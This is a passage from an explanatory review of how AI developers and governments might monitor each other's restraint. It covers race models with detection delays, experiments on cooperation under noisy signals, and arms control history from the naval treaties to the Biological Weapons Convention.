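The rival most likely to believe a warning is one that could almost verify the evidence itself, but that rival is probably also close in capability. By the reasoning of Emery-Xu and colleagues, close rivals are the most likely to cut corners when they learn where they stand. A warning may therefore be believed mainly by competitors that will take it as proof of a tight race. An outside evaluator that both sides trust could confirm the danger to a rival that could not reproduce the evidence, so a rival would not need to be close in capability to believe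 the warning. Companies in one country can hire the same evaluator more easily than hostile governments can agree on one.

A race may not slow even when everyone believes a disaster is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited AI accident that raises everyone's estimate of how bad a larger one would be. In its winner-takes-all model, the warning shot hardly changes the pressure to deploy first. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the race speeds up.

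Suppose a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it wins and 20% if its rival does. Winning then lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. If an accident makes disaster look twice as bad, that reduction is worth twice as much to the developer. Both developers can reason this way, although at most one of them can be right that its rival's winning would be more dangerous.

This conflicts with the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which both states pause once they see catastrophe as bad enough. The two models differ in what the loser gets. If coming second is worth almost nothing, as in the winner-takes-all model, holding back has little value however frightening the accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* therefore predicts that a warning shot will help only if it leads to rules that change the payoffs, such as legal liability or an agreement to share the winner's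 gains.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

The value of news that a rival has stopped depends on how quickly it arrives. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

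If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition can push the technology past the point where a monopolist would stop, but only up to a limit. That limit is the point at which a firm would want to stop if it expected its rival's technology to advance no further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and then want to stop too.

If firms notice only after a delay that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first is exposed. Its technology stands still while the rival's improves, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

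Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the danger is constant. If one unit of time is a year, a year of development multiplies a firm's profit by 1.65, a year of the rival's development cuts it by 22%, and the chance of disaster during a year of racing is 63%. Each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, 1.18 times if both race forever, and 0.74 times if it stops but its rival never does.

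In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium if a stop takes more than 15 years on average to detect. This 15-year limit is so long because the race is so deadly. If the yearly chance of disaster is 45% and firms discount future profits at 30% a year instead of 10%, the limit is 2.3 years. Racing forever is the worst outcome beyond the limit, but there are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

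When detection is faster than the limit in this example, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. They may still go too far, because each would rather be the second to stop and keep a small lead. That lead is worth little if detection is fast, while every extra month of racing endangers both firms. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh prove that once monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the detection delay.

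### Why faster detection can first do harm

The calculation so far assumes that each firm knows the other would stop under the right conditions. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that never stops. Trust is the probability that a rival is willing to stop. The equilibria fall into three zones, shown below for the example, with an average detection delay of 24 months.

| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
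|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Stopping at once is an equilibrium, and the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises |

At 50% trust, that upper limit is about 4%. In the middle zone, willing firms will stop if each expects the other to stop at the same time, but neither will stop first.

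Faster detection changes these boundaries in opposite directions. Suppose trust is 10%, so there is a 90% chance that the rival never stops. Stopping beside such a rival leaves a firm 0.44 worse off than racing, which makes the expected loss 0.39. A firm will stop only if its expected gain from the chance that the rival is willing to stop exceeds 0.39.

If both firms plan to stop at once, one firm could instead keep going until it sees that the rival has really stopped. With fast detection, the firm loses little by waiting, so it gains less from stopping immediately. But if the firm has to stop first, a willing rival will follow sooner when detection is fast, which increases the gain from stopping.

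| Average detection delay | Expected gain from stopping at the agreed time instead of waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first instead of racing forever | Is either gain above 0.39? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.45 | 0.21 | Yes, for stopping together |
| 12 months | 0.31 | 0.35 | No |
| 6 months | 0.19 | 0.51 | Yes, for stopping first |

Cutting the delay from 24 months to 12 therefore removes the only equilibrium in which the firms stop, and they race until disaster. Cutting it to six months makes stopping possible again, but now one firm stops first and the other follows. With a six-month delay, the probability that two firms willing to stop will still race forever is up to 59%. With instant detection it is still up to 20%, because each firm has to risk stopping beside a rival that never will.

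Such low levels of trust are enough only because racing is so likely to end in disaster in this example. With a 45% yearly chance of disaster and a 30% discount rate, the same pattern appears at 60% trust. Stopping together is possible when the delay is between 35 and 48 months, only racing is possible between 13 and 35 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile below 13 months. Unlike the published example, this version also meets the paper's assumption that firms discount future profits faster than joint progress raises them.

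The danger zone matters to anyone planning inspections because a modest improvement in monitoring could leave two distrustful rivals worse off. This could happen if better monitoring makes each side want to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but doesn't make it safe to stop first. They could avoid this by agreeing on who stops first, but that side would then need some protection, such as collateral from the other.

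### Where these results would fail

The result about racing forever depends on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems stay dangerous, stopping removes only the extra risk that further progress would add. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case a severe but constant danger gives firms no reason to stop, and the example above has that kind of danger. Firms that face a high risk of losing everything have less to protect, so raising the risk evenly makes them race longer.

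Stopping is also permanent in the model, but a real developer can usually start again. The ability to restart could help, because the threat of a renewed race can persuade both sides to stop earlier. It can also allow races that go past the limit, because the proof of the limit assumes that a stopped firm stays stopped. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can pause and resume and existing systems can stay dangerous, and a longer detection delay can still destroy cooperation. The case for prompt detection between firms that know each other to be rational therefore does not depend on stopping being permanent.

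Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also describe the United States and China. Detection delays are probably longer between states than between companies, which share suppliers and hire each other's staff. Trust is probably lower too, so states are more likely than companies to be in the zone where every equilibrium is a race.

The model's payoffs fit states less well than firms. In the model, a firm that falls behind earns less but survives, and greater harm from a rival's progress makes stopping easier, because an endless race does more of that harm than a short detection delay. The opposite holds for a government that fears a rival could disarm it within the detection delay. Those months are the most dangerous period for that government, and the 15-year limit in the example would be far too long.

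## Experiments with noisy monitoring, disclosure and signals

The models described so far assume that players work out their best strategy and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption by paying people, usually students, to play similar games. In a typical monitoring experiment, two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma over a computer network. After each round the game continues with a fixed probability, such as 90%. This probability has the same role as *d* in the earlier calculations, because a payoff that may never arrive is worth less than an immediate one.

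### How cooperation falls as signals get noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 undergraduates at Ohio State University. In each round, a player earned 25 points if both players cooperated and 16 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 28 and the other player 15. Neither saw the other's choice, but both saw the same number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had cheated and 16 if both had. The number included a random error, whose average size was 1, 4 or 10 points depending on the session. As in Green and Porter's cartel, a low number could result from cheating or bad luck. With an average error of 4, a number below 19 would occur 39% of the time when both cooperated and 61% of the time when one cheated.

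Selfish players can still cooperate at that level of noise if they are willing to punish. According to the paper's equations, their best plan is to stop cooperating for good the first time the number falls below about 14. This rule raises a false alarm in 12% of rounds and catches only 19% of violations, but that is just enough to deter cheating. With an average error of 10, no such rule works.

The table compares this theoretical limit with what players achieved. On its scale, 0% is what two players would earn if they always cheated, and 100% is what they would earn if they always cooperated.

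| What players saw | Theoretical limit | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| The other player's choice | 100% | 85% |
| A number with an average error of 1 | 95% | 77% |
| A number with an average error of 4 | 49% | 70% |
| A number with an average error of 10 | 0% | 47% |
| Nothing until the game ended | 0% | 27% |
| The other player's choice, but with a new partner every round | 0% | 42% |

Players earned less each time the error grew, and each drop was statistically significant. People who met a new partner every round still got 42%, so some cooperation needed no threat of punishment. Playing repeatedly with one partner whose choices were visible added 43 percentage points. That gain fell to 35 points with an average error of 1, 28 with an error of 4, and 5 with an error of 10, which was not distinguishable from zero. A single cheat moved the number by only 2, so an average error of 4 is large,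 and the benefit of monitoring faded fairly slowly.

The theory correctly predicted the direction of the change but not the amounts. At an average error of 4, players did better than selfish players could, presumably because some of them did not cheat even when cheating would have earned them more. With accurate signals they fell short of the limit because some cheated from the start. With experience, play moved closer to the theory. Payoffs rose from game to game where the theory allows cooperation and fell where it doesn't. By the last game, 85% of players cooperated in the first round in the three conditions where cooperation was theoretically possible, compared with 41% in the others.

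In most conditions, the rule that best fit players' choices was to cooperate if the latest number was above some cut-off and to cheat if it was below. They went back to cooperating as soon as a good number appeared, rather than ending cooperation for good as punishment.

### Giving a partner the benefit of the doubt

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), a computer sometimes reversed a player's actual move, whereas noise in the Ohio State experiment affected only what players saw. The 384 subjects, at a Harvard laboratory, played a series of games that lasted about eight rounds on average. In the most generous version, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so an apparent betrayal could have been an accident.

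| Chance that the computer reversed a move | Share of choices that were cooperative | Players who kept cooperating after a partner's first betrayal | Players who returned to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

In Fudenberg and colleagues' *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, errors in one move out of 16 did no measurable damage to cooperation, because players became much more lenient. When errors were twice as common, cooperation fell by about 20 percentage points, although players were still more lenient than they were without errors. The researchers were surprised that leniency did not keep rising with the error rate. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

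Many players wrote afterwards that they had put a partner's first apparent betrayal down to error. This was sensible if the partner already had even a short record of cooperation, but not if the betrayal came in the first round. At the higher error rate, an estimated 23% of players tried to cheat in every round. Suppose the other 77% always meant to cooperate. A partner who seems to cheat in the first round is then 68% likely to be a habitual cheat. If the partner seemed to cooperate in the first round and to cheat in the second, the probability is 23%, the same as before the game started. If the apparent cheating comes after two cooperative rounds, it is only 4%.

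Players were more lenient when they had more to gain from cooperation. With one move in eight reversed, and cooperation giving the partner only 1.5 times what it cost the player, cooperation cannot be sustained in theory, but 32% of choices were cooperative. The share was 49% when the benefit was twice the cost, and about 60% when it was 2.5 or four times the cost. At every ratio above 1.5, cooperative players earned more than uncooperative ones, and the most successful waited for a second or third betrayal before responding.

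A partner can exploit this patience by cheating every other round, which never triggers retaliation from a player who waits for two betrayals in a row. In the generous version without errors, that partner would average 7 points a round instead of the 6 from steady cooperation, and the patient player would average 2. Fudenberg and colleagues tested for this pattern and did not find it in a significant share of players. Students in a 90-minute session may not have had time to discover it. Two governments that each knew the other would ignore isolated anomalies would have years to do so. This is a reason for an inspectorate to keep a running total of small anomalies instead of judging each one on its own.

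Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency. At the end of each session, subjects decided how much money to share with a stranger who could not respond. From these decisions and a survey, Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that social preferences mattered little when self-interest strongly favoured cooperation. The result is therefore somewhat more relevant to governments, which may have strategic reasons to be patient with a rival even without goodwill.

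### Shared and private evidence

Governments often hold evidence about a rival that the rival never sees, and in theory this makes cooperation much harder. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) tested this with 206 subjects at New York University in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. In one condition, players saw each other's choices. In the other two, they saw signals about those choices that were right 90% of the time. Both players saw both signals in one of these conditions, while in the other each player saw only the signal about the other's choice. Payoffs were the same on average in all three conditions. The figures below for choices across all rounds come from the last four games of each session.

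| | Players saw each other's choices | Both saw both noisy signals | Each saw only one noisy signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that were cooperative | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperated again after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after cheating and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share of players with lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

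Noise did not reduce cooperation. With shared noisy signals, it rose from 46% to 58%, a statistically significant increase. Lenient strategies were estimated to be more common with private signals than with full information, but that difference was not statistically significant. Players who had always cooperated were, however, clearly more forgiving of a first bad signal. If the players with shared noisy signals had stopped cooperating for good at the first bad one, they would have faced a 19% chance of a breakdown in every round and captured only 37% of the gains from cooperation.

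Players with private signals cooperated as much as those with full information, though theory suggests that cooperation on private evidence requires carefully randomised responses. Partners also made the same choice about as often, in 66% of rounds compared with 72% under full information. The most common cooperative strategy among players with private signals, used by an estimated 20% of them, was to keep a count. The count starts at zero, rises by one with each good signal and falls by one with each bad signal, within limits of plus and minus two. The player cooperates unless the count is below zero. Once the count reaches two, the player keeps cooperating after two bad signals in a row and retaliates after a third.

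The published version of the study, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), concludes that changes in strategy reduced the damage that noise did to efficiency. Aoyagi and colleagues point out that the Ohio State players also adapted, by lowering their cut-off for punishment as the error grew. Under Kandori's theorem, better signals make more cooperation possible, but people given better signals don't necessarily achieve it and may use the signals to punish sooner.

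Cooperation fell steadily with noise at Ohio State but not at Harvard or New York, perhaps because the signals differed. At Ohio State, players saw a single number that fell by the same amount whichever player had cheated. In New York, players who saw both signals could tell which player the evidence pointed to, and whether a partner who had stopped cooperating was responding to a bad signal. This fits the theory of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, in which cooperation is easier to sustain when evidence helps to identify who cheated. But the experiments also differed in payoffs, players and the size of the errors, so comparing them cannot establish that the signals caused the difference in cooperation.

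In New York, even players with private signals saw the full record of choices and signals after each game, before they met their next partner, so they could learn how often a bad signal had been a mistake. Governments rarely get that feedback. An older experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, which Aoyagi and Fréchette describe, shows its importance more clearly. The experimenters occasionally falsified the payoff that a player saw, and players cooperated less if nobody told them afterwards. Telling both sides of an AI agreement that an earlier alarm was false could therefore help preserve later cooperation, even if the news came too late to prevent a response.

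Faster information and faster responses have less certain effects. Cason and Khan found no significant difference in what people gave to a common fund when information about past contributions was immediate rather than delayed. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo had people choose output in a market with noisy price information, and varied how long they had to wait before changing their output. Responding quickly normally supports collusion because it leaves a cheat less time to profit, but this advantage disappeared when monitoring was noisy. Their explanation is that players who can react at once may punish on too little evidence. A faster restart helps in Gan's model, where every discovery is genuine, but with error-prone inspectors, a short period for checking an alarm might be worth the extra time it gives a real cheat.

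### Promises before and after a decision

Charness tested Aumann's claim that a promise to cooperate carries no information if the sender gains from the other side's cooperation whether or not the sender keeps the promise. In Barcelona, 252 students and others played ten rounds in groups of six with changing partners. One player in each pair could send a written message about what they intended to do. One version used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, so a player should cooperate only if the partner was at least 87.5% likely to do so.

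| Game | Pairs in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message sent before the sender chose | 86% |
| Stag hunt, message sent after the sender chose | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message sent before the sender chose | 2% |

Aumann's prediction failed when the message came first. With Aumann's payoffs, senders who promised to cooperate did so 89% of the time, just above the 87.5% needed to make believing them rational. When pairs could communicate, making cooperation riskier had little effect on how often they succeeded.

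When senders had already made their choice, results varied widely between the six groups. Two cooperated almost all the time, two almost never, and two were still divided after ten rounds. Promises to cooperate were followed by cooperation every time in one group and only 7% of the time in another. On the most cautious statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. An observer could not have predicted from a promise's wording whether it was reliable.

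In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, and about one in ten of those kept the promise. The promises did not persuade receivers, who cooperated about as rarely. These results are close to what theory predicts, and they mean the value of an AI developer's pledge depends heavily on whether the developer would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone.

Experiments in which both players sent messages give weaker evidence that talk helps than the Barcelona result does. Charness reports that Clark, Kay and Sefton had pairs exchange messages simultaneously in two games. In the first, a player who planned to play safe gained nothing from the other's cooperation, and players who had both promised to cooperate did so 96% of the time. In the second, such a player did gain, which is the feature Aumann objected to, and players who had both promised to cooperate did so only 50%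 of the time. When the Barcelona subjects played with the payoffs from the second game but only one player sent messages, both cooperated in 84% of pairs. Some of the gap may be due to different subjects and the use of written instead of computer messages, but simultaneous promises may also be harder to trust. Rival governments and companies usually both make announcements, often after committing money to a training run, so Charness's best result is a poor guide to their behaviour.

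### People are too trusting of silence

In the theory of unravelling, an audience assumes the worst about a sender that withholds a result, so every sender except the worst discloses. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which senders could report private information truthfully or say nothing. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses about the senders' information.

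The earlier example of four developers with scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 shows why this mistake matters. If everyone knows that all four have run the test, a rational rival infers that a silent developer scored 30. Suppose rivals instead assume that a silent developer scored 55. The developers with 50 and 30 then both do better by staying silent. Their average score is 40, so rivals overestimate a silent developer by 15 points on average. If the scores are probabilities of restraint and a rival holds back when the probability is above 50%, it would hold back when it should race.

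Dye's theory also predicts that senders will hide bad results, but because the audience does not know whether there is a result to hide. In this experiment, senders hid bad results because receivers misjudged what silence meant. The two causes need different remedies. With a public register of tests, rivals would know that a result exists, but they could still draw the wrong conclusion when a developer does not disclose it. To learn the right one, they would need to find out afterwards what silent developers had been hiding, which happens only when leaks, court cases or later publications reveal old results.

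A rival may be able to check only some of what a developer tells it. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) reports an experiment in which a sender made two claims and the receiver could verify only one. Receivers saw the sender's best evidence more often when the sender chose which claim could be checked, but their payoffs were not significantly different when they chose for themselves. This is mild evidence that inspectors lose less than they might fear by letting the inspected side pick the evidence, at least when they know exactly how many claims there are.

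### How receivers read costly signals

In theory, sunk costs are persuasive because a sender who lacked resolve would not pay them. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three experiments on a deterrence game in which randomly chosen senders had more reason than others to stand firm. These senders were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but receivers backed down less often than the senders expected. The theory assumes that both sides read the signal in the same way, and here they did not.

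A receiver has to estimate how likely each type of sender is to send a costly signal, and rational people can disagree about this. Suppose two officials are both 50% sure that a rival AI developer is restrained, and the developer delays a profitable model. Both believe a restrained developer would do this 90% of the time. The first thinks an unrestrained developer would do so 30% of the time, so her confidence rises to 75%. The second thinks an unrestrained developer would probably delay too, to hide its lead, and puts the chance at 80%, so his confidence rises only to 53%. If the threshold for holding back is 60%, the first official recommends holding back and the second does not. A developer that expected the first official's response but got the second's would have given up profit for little added trust.

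A signal that takes effort to send can also produce trust that the sender hasn't earned. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) varied how much effort a person had to put into making a promise. Receivers more often trusted promises that had taken more effort, but the people who made them were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, receivers didn't believe that the more laborious promises were more reliable, so ordinary inference doesn't easily explain their behaviour. Honest and dishonest senders could both make the effort, so it should not have revealed which senders were honest.

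Receivers responded too little to an informative cost in Quek's deterrence game, and too much to a cost that revealed almost nothing in Bradley's trust game. These results suggest that a costly signal is an unreliable way to influence a rival unless the rival understands why a sender of the wrong type would not have paid the cost. In a later review of such work, Quek called the evidence on costly signals mixed and noted that policymakers rarely mention the logic of sunk costs when they send them. Neither experiment involved a government trying to show that it was harmless.

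### From students to governments

Experimenters assign people at random to different conditions, so they can tell what caused a change in behaviour, which historians of arms control seldom can. If people do worse when only the noise in their signals increases, the noise is responsible. The experiments are also a fair test of whether ordinary people can do the reasoning that a theory requires. Players at all three American laboratories found workable strategies for noisy evidence without training, which makes it harder to argue that cooperation on imperfect evidence is too complicated to be practical.

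The levels of cooperation are much less informative, because the stakes were tiny. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained about 5 cents a round at Ohio State and about 7 cents at Harvard. Players who were lenient by mistake lost little, and the next game began afresh. A government that ignores a true sign of a secret AI programme might never get a second chance, so it has reason to be less patient than the students. The Harvard results give some support to this, since people were less willing to cooperate when they had less to gain from it. No experiment described here included an outcome in which both sides lose everything. The possibility of such an outcome could make governments either more careful or more fearful.

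Players also had information that governments lack. In the monitoring experiments, they knew the error rate of the signals, both sides' payoffs and the chance that the game would continue, and they played repeatedly. Nobody knows how often inspectors of AI data centres would miss a violation or report a false one. Players who learned to ignore a single bad signal when the error rate was one in 16 might not have done so if they hadn't known the rate.

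In surveys that ask people what they would do in an imaginary crisis, respondents also face no consequences for a wrong answer or for sounding tough or generous. These surveys are better evidence of how people interpret a signal than of how a government would act on one. A leader has advisers, intelligence reports and domestic opponents, and may have to explain in public why a suspicious signal led to no response.

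Aoyagi and Fréchette summarise research on a group with more at stake than the students, the American railway cartel of the 1880s that Green and Porter's theory describes. Ellison re-examined the cartel's records in 1994 and found prices much closer to the monopoly level than earlier researchers had. Ellison also estimated that the threat of price wars was too weak to deter cheating, and found signs of secret price cuts. The railways therefore cooperated more than the estimated threat can explain, as the students did when the average error was 4. But the railways had side contacts and a shared office, which the students at separate computers did not have, and a failed price agreement threatened the railways only with lost revenue.

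## What arms control and intelligence history shows

Governments that misread evidence about rivals' weapons have suffered far greater losses than the few cents students lost by misreading a signal in the laboratory. Governments have also signed arms treaties knowing they could not see everything the other side did.

### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016. They could save much of that by agreeing to limit arms, but they seldom do. Each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. Unrestricted inspections could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse them because inspectors would learn other things as well. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons can also show how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security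 trade-off.

Monitoring under an agreement must therefore catch enough violations to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence requires catching 30% of violations, and that spies and satellites alone catch 10%. Without inspections, the inspecting state values the agreement at 10 and an attack at 7. Each extra 10 points of detection reveals enough about the other side's defences to raise the value of an attack by 1. Attacking becomes the better choice once detection passes 40%, so any level between 30% and 40% works. If each extra 10 points raises the value of an attack by 2, the limit falls to 25%, which is below the 30% needed for deterrence, so no level of inspection works.

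Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, a state would gain nothing by cheating that it could not gain by arming openly without an agreement. The proof assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of them would not change the main result.

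The trade-off is harsher when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors then have to visit more places more often. It is also harsher when the weapon is kept near other secrets. Inspectors can check whether a state is producing bomb-grade uranium by visiting a few large plants, but checking for work on the bomb itself might take them into many military bases. Satellites can ease the problem because they need nobody's permission. A trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying can also ease it, if neither side can plant spies in it.

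### Battleships, armies and aircraft

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the first, between the world wars, naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long.

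The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Countries with conscription could call up trained men quickly, and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain opposed them, partly because its stocks of war material were so low that ministers feared inspectors would show France that Britain's promise to defend it was worthless.

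Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have verified such limits, since British and French officials thought that Allied supervision of Germany after the First World War had worked. The officials' opinion is weak evidence, because the German army opened a secret flying school in the Soviet Union while Allied inspectors were still in Germany.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain which weapons present the harshest trade-off between inspecting closely and protecting secrets. In their account, it depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more about other military and business activities when the technology is widespread. They sorted 24 weapons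 technologies into 29 episodes, counting a technology twice if its character changed.

| Military and civilian uses | How widely armies and businesses use it | Examples | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Long-range rockets since 1970 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 | 16, of which victors imposed 3 on defeated countries |
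| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 | 5 | 1, without verification |

The American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons show why the last group does so badly. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans could not prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, and that close inspection of satellites would expose American secrets. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

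Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong to this last group and conclude that efforts to control it face insurmountable problems. Their evidence only partly supports this. They assigned the categories themselves, already knowing which negotiations had succeeded, and the group has only five members, including the motor vehicle. They also left out components such as microprocessors, although many proposals for AI would limit large collections of specialised chips, which may be closer to nuclear material than to software.

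A technology can also become easier or harder to control over time. Satellites and drones were easier to control when they were new and had few uses. Long-range rockets became easier to control because military missiles went into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads.

### When partial assurance was enough

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept the inspections either. Eight years later the two countries signed SALT I, which relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to a growing difference between military and civilian rockets. In 1962 American analysts could already find Soviet launch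 sites, but military and civilian programmes shared them. By 1971 the analysts could tell the two programmes apart. The two explanations are compatible.

The United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the missiles inside them, so SALT I limited launchers and not warheads. Both countries went on to put several warheads on a single missile. Spending on other weapons also continued under the interwar naval treaties. An agreement that covers only what rivals can see may shift the competition to hidden capabilities.

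The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles travelled on vehicles that could move at night. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time. When agreement was close, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether. The two sides settled on a short list of sites and permanent inspectors at the gate of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one with an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by scanning the second stage at the gate, without seeing the rest of the design.

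The American and Soviet governments both understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some missiles. They could accept this partly because each had thousands of other nuclear weapons that could hit the same targets, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Soviet leaders also became less afraid of inspection because they concluded that their generals mainly wanted to hide waste and disorganisation. Exposing these would be embarrassing but would not help the Americans win a war.

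### Adequate, effective and in time

American presidents did not demand certainty from these treaties. The Nixon administration's standard for SALT was "adequate" verification, meaning that monitoring would reveal any cheating large enough to threaten the United States in time for it to respond. Reagan's officials considered this too lenient and asked for "effective" verification. But the definition that Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze gave the Senate in 1988 was nearly the same. The United States had to be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit from it. In practice, the newer standard meant more on-site inspections. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of small violations.

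Under either standard, the amount of monitoring required depends on how much a violation would matter. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters far more when nobody else has any.

The standards also depend on time, since slow detection can be enough if a violation takes even longer to complete. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The Soviet Union had been building it for several years but had not finished it. In 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down.

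Early detection did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. In 1992, 14 years before the country's first nuclear test, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, count the case as a partial success, because the agency could only expose a violation and other governments had to act on it. The evidence led to an agreement in 1994, which later collapsed. Monitoring gave neighbours early warning, but not the assurance they needed that North Korea would remain unarmed.

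Governments can also be slow to act on what they know. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to protect the negotiating process and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The end of the intermediate-range treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile but did not leave the treaty until 2019, by which time, it said, Russia had deployed the missile. Slow responses made cooperation end sooner in Gan's model of an AI pause.

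### The missile gap

When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans could see that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles. American intelligence estimated what Soviet factories could build and warned that the Soviets might have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years of deploying their first. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

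The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. President Eisenhower had doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large deployment. But the flights had covered only part of the country, and he could not publish the evidence without revealing how he got it.

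The error strengthened the case for a rapid American build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It also harmed the Soviet Union, which had encouraged it by bluffing. Once the bluff failed, the Soviet Union was far behind a rival that was now building faster, and historians often count this among Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. The analysts had inferred what the Soviet Union was building from what it could build. An AI company's rivals could make the same mistake if they inferred what it was building from its stock of chips.

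### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspections. The United States had already given up its offensive programme, the Soviet Union signed, and many governments considered the matter largely settled. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this explanation plausible.

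The anthrax had escaped from a military plant. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had expanded its biological weapons programme after signing, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a leading scientist defected in 1989, and the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Other countries had relied on the ban for almost two decades while the Soviet Union was breaking it.

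The Soviet signature on the Biological Weapons Convention was not evidence of compliance, since a country that planned to cheat would also have signed. Inspection would have been difficult because vaccine research and weapons research use much the same equipment. Even after the Soviet programme came to light, the United States opposed routine inspections, mainly to protect its own work on defences against germ weapons.

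### Two opposite mistakes about Iraq

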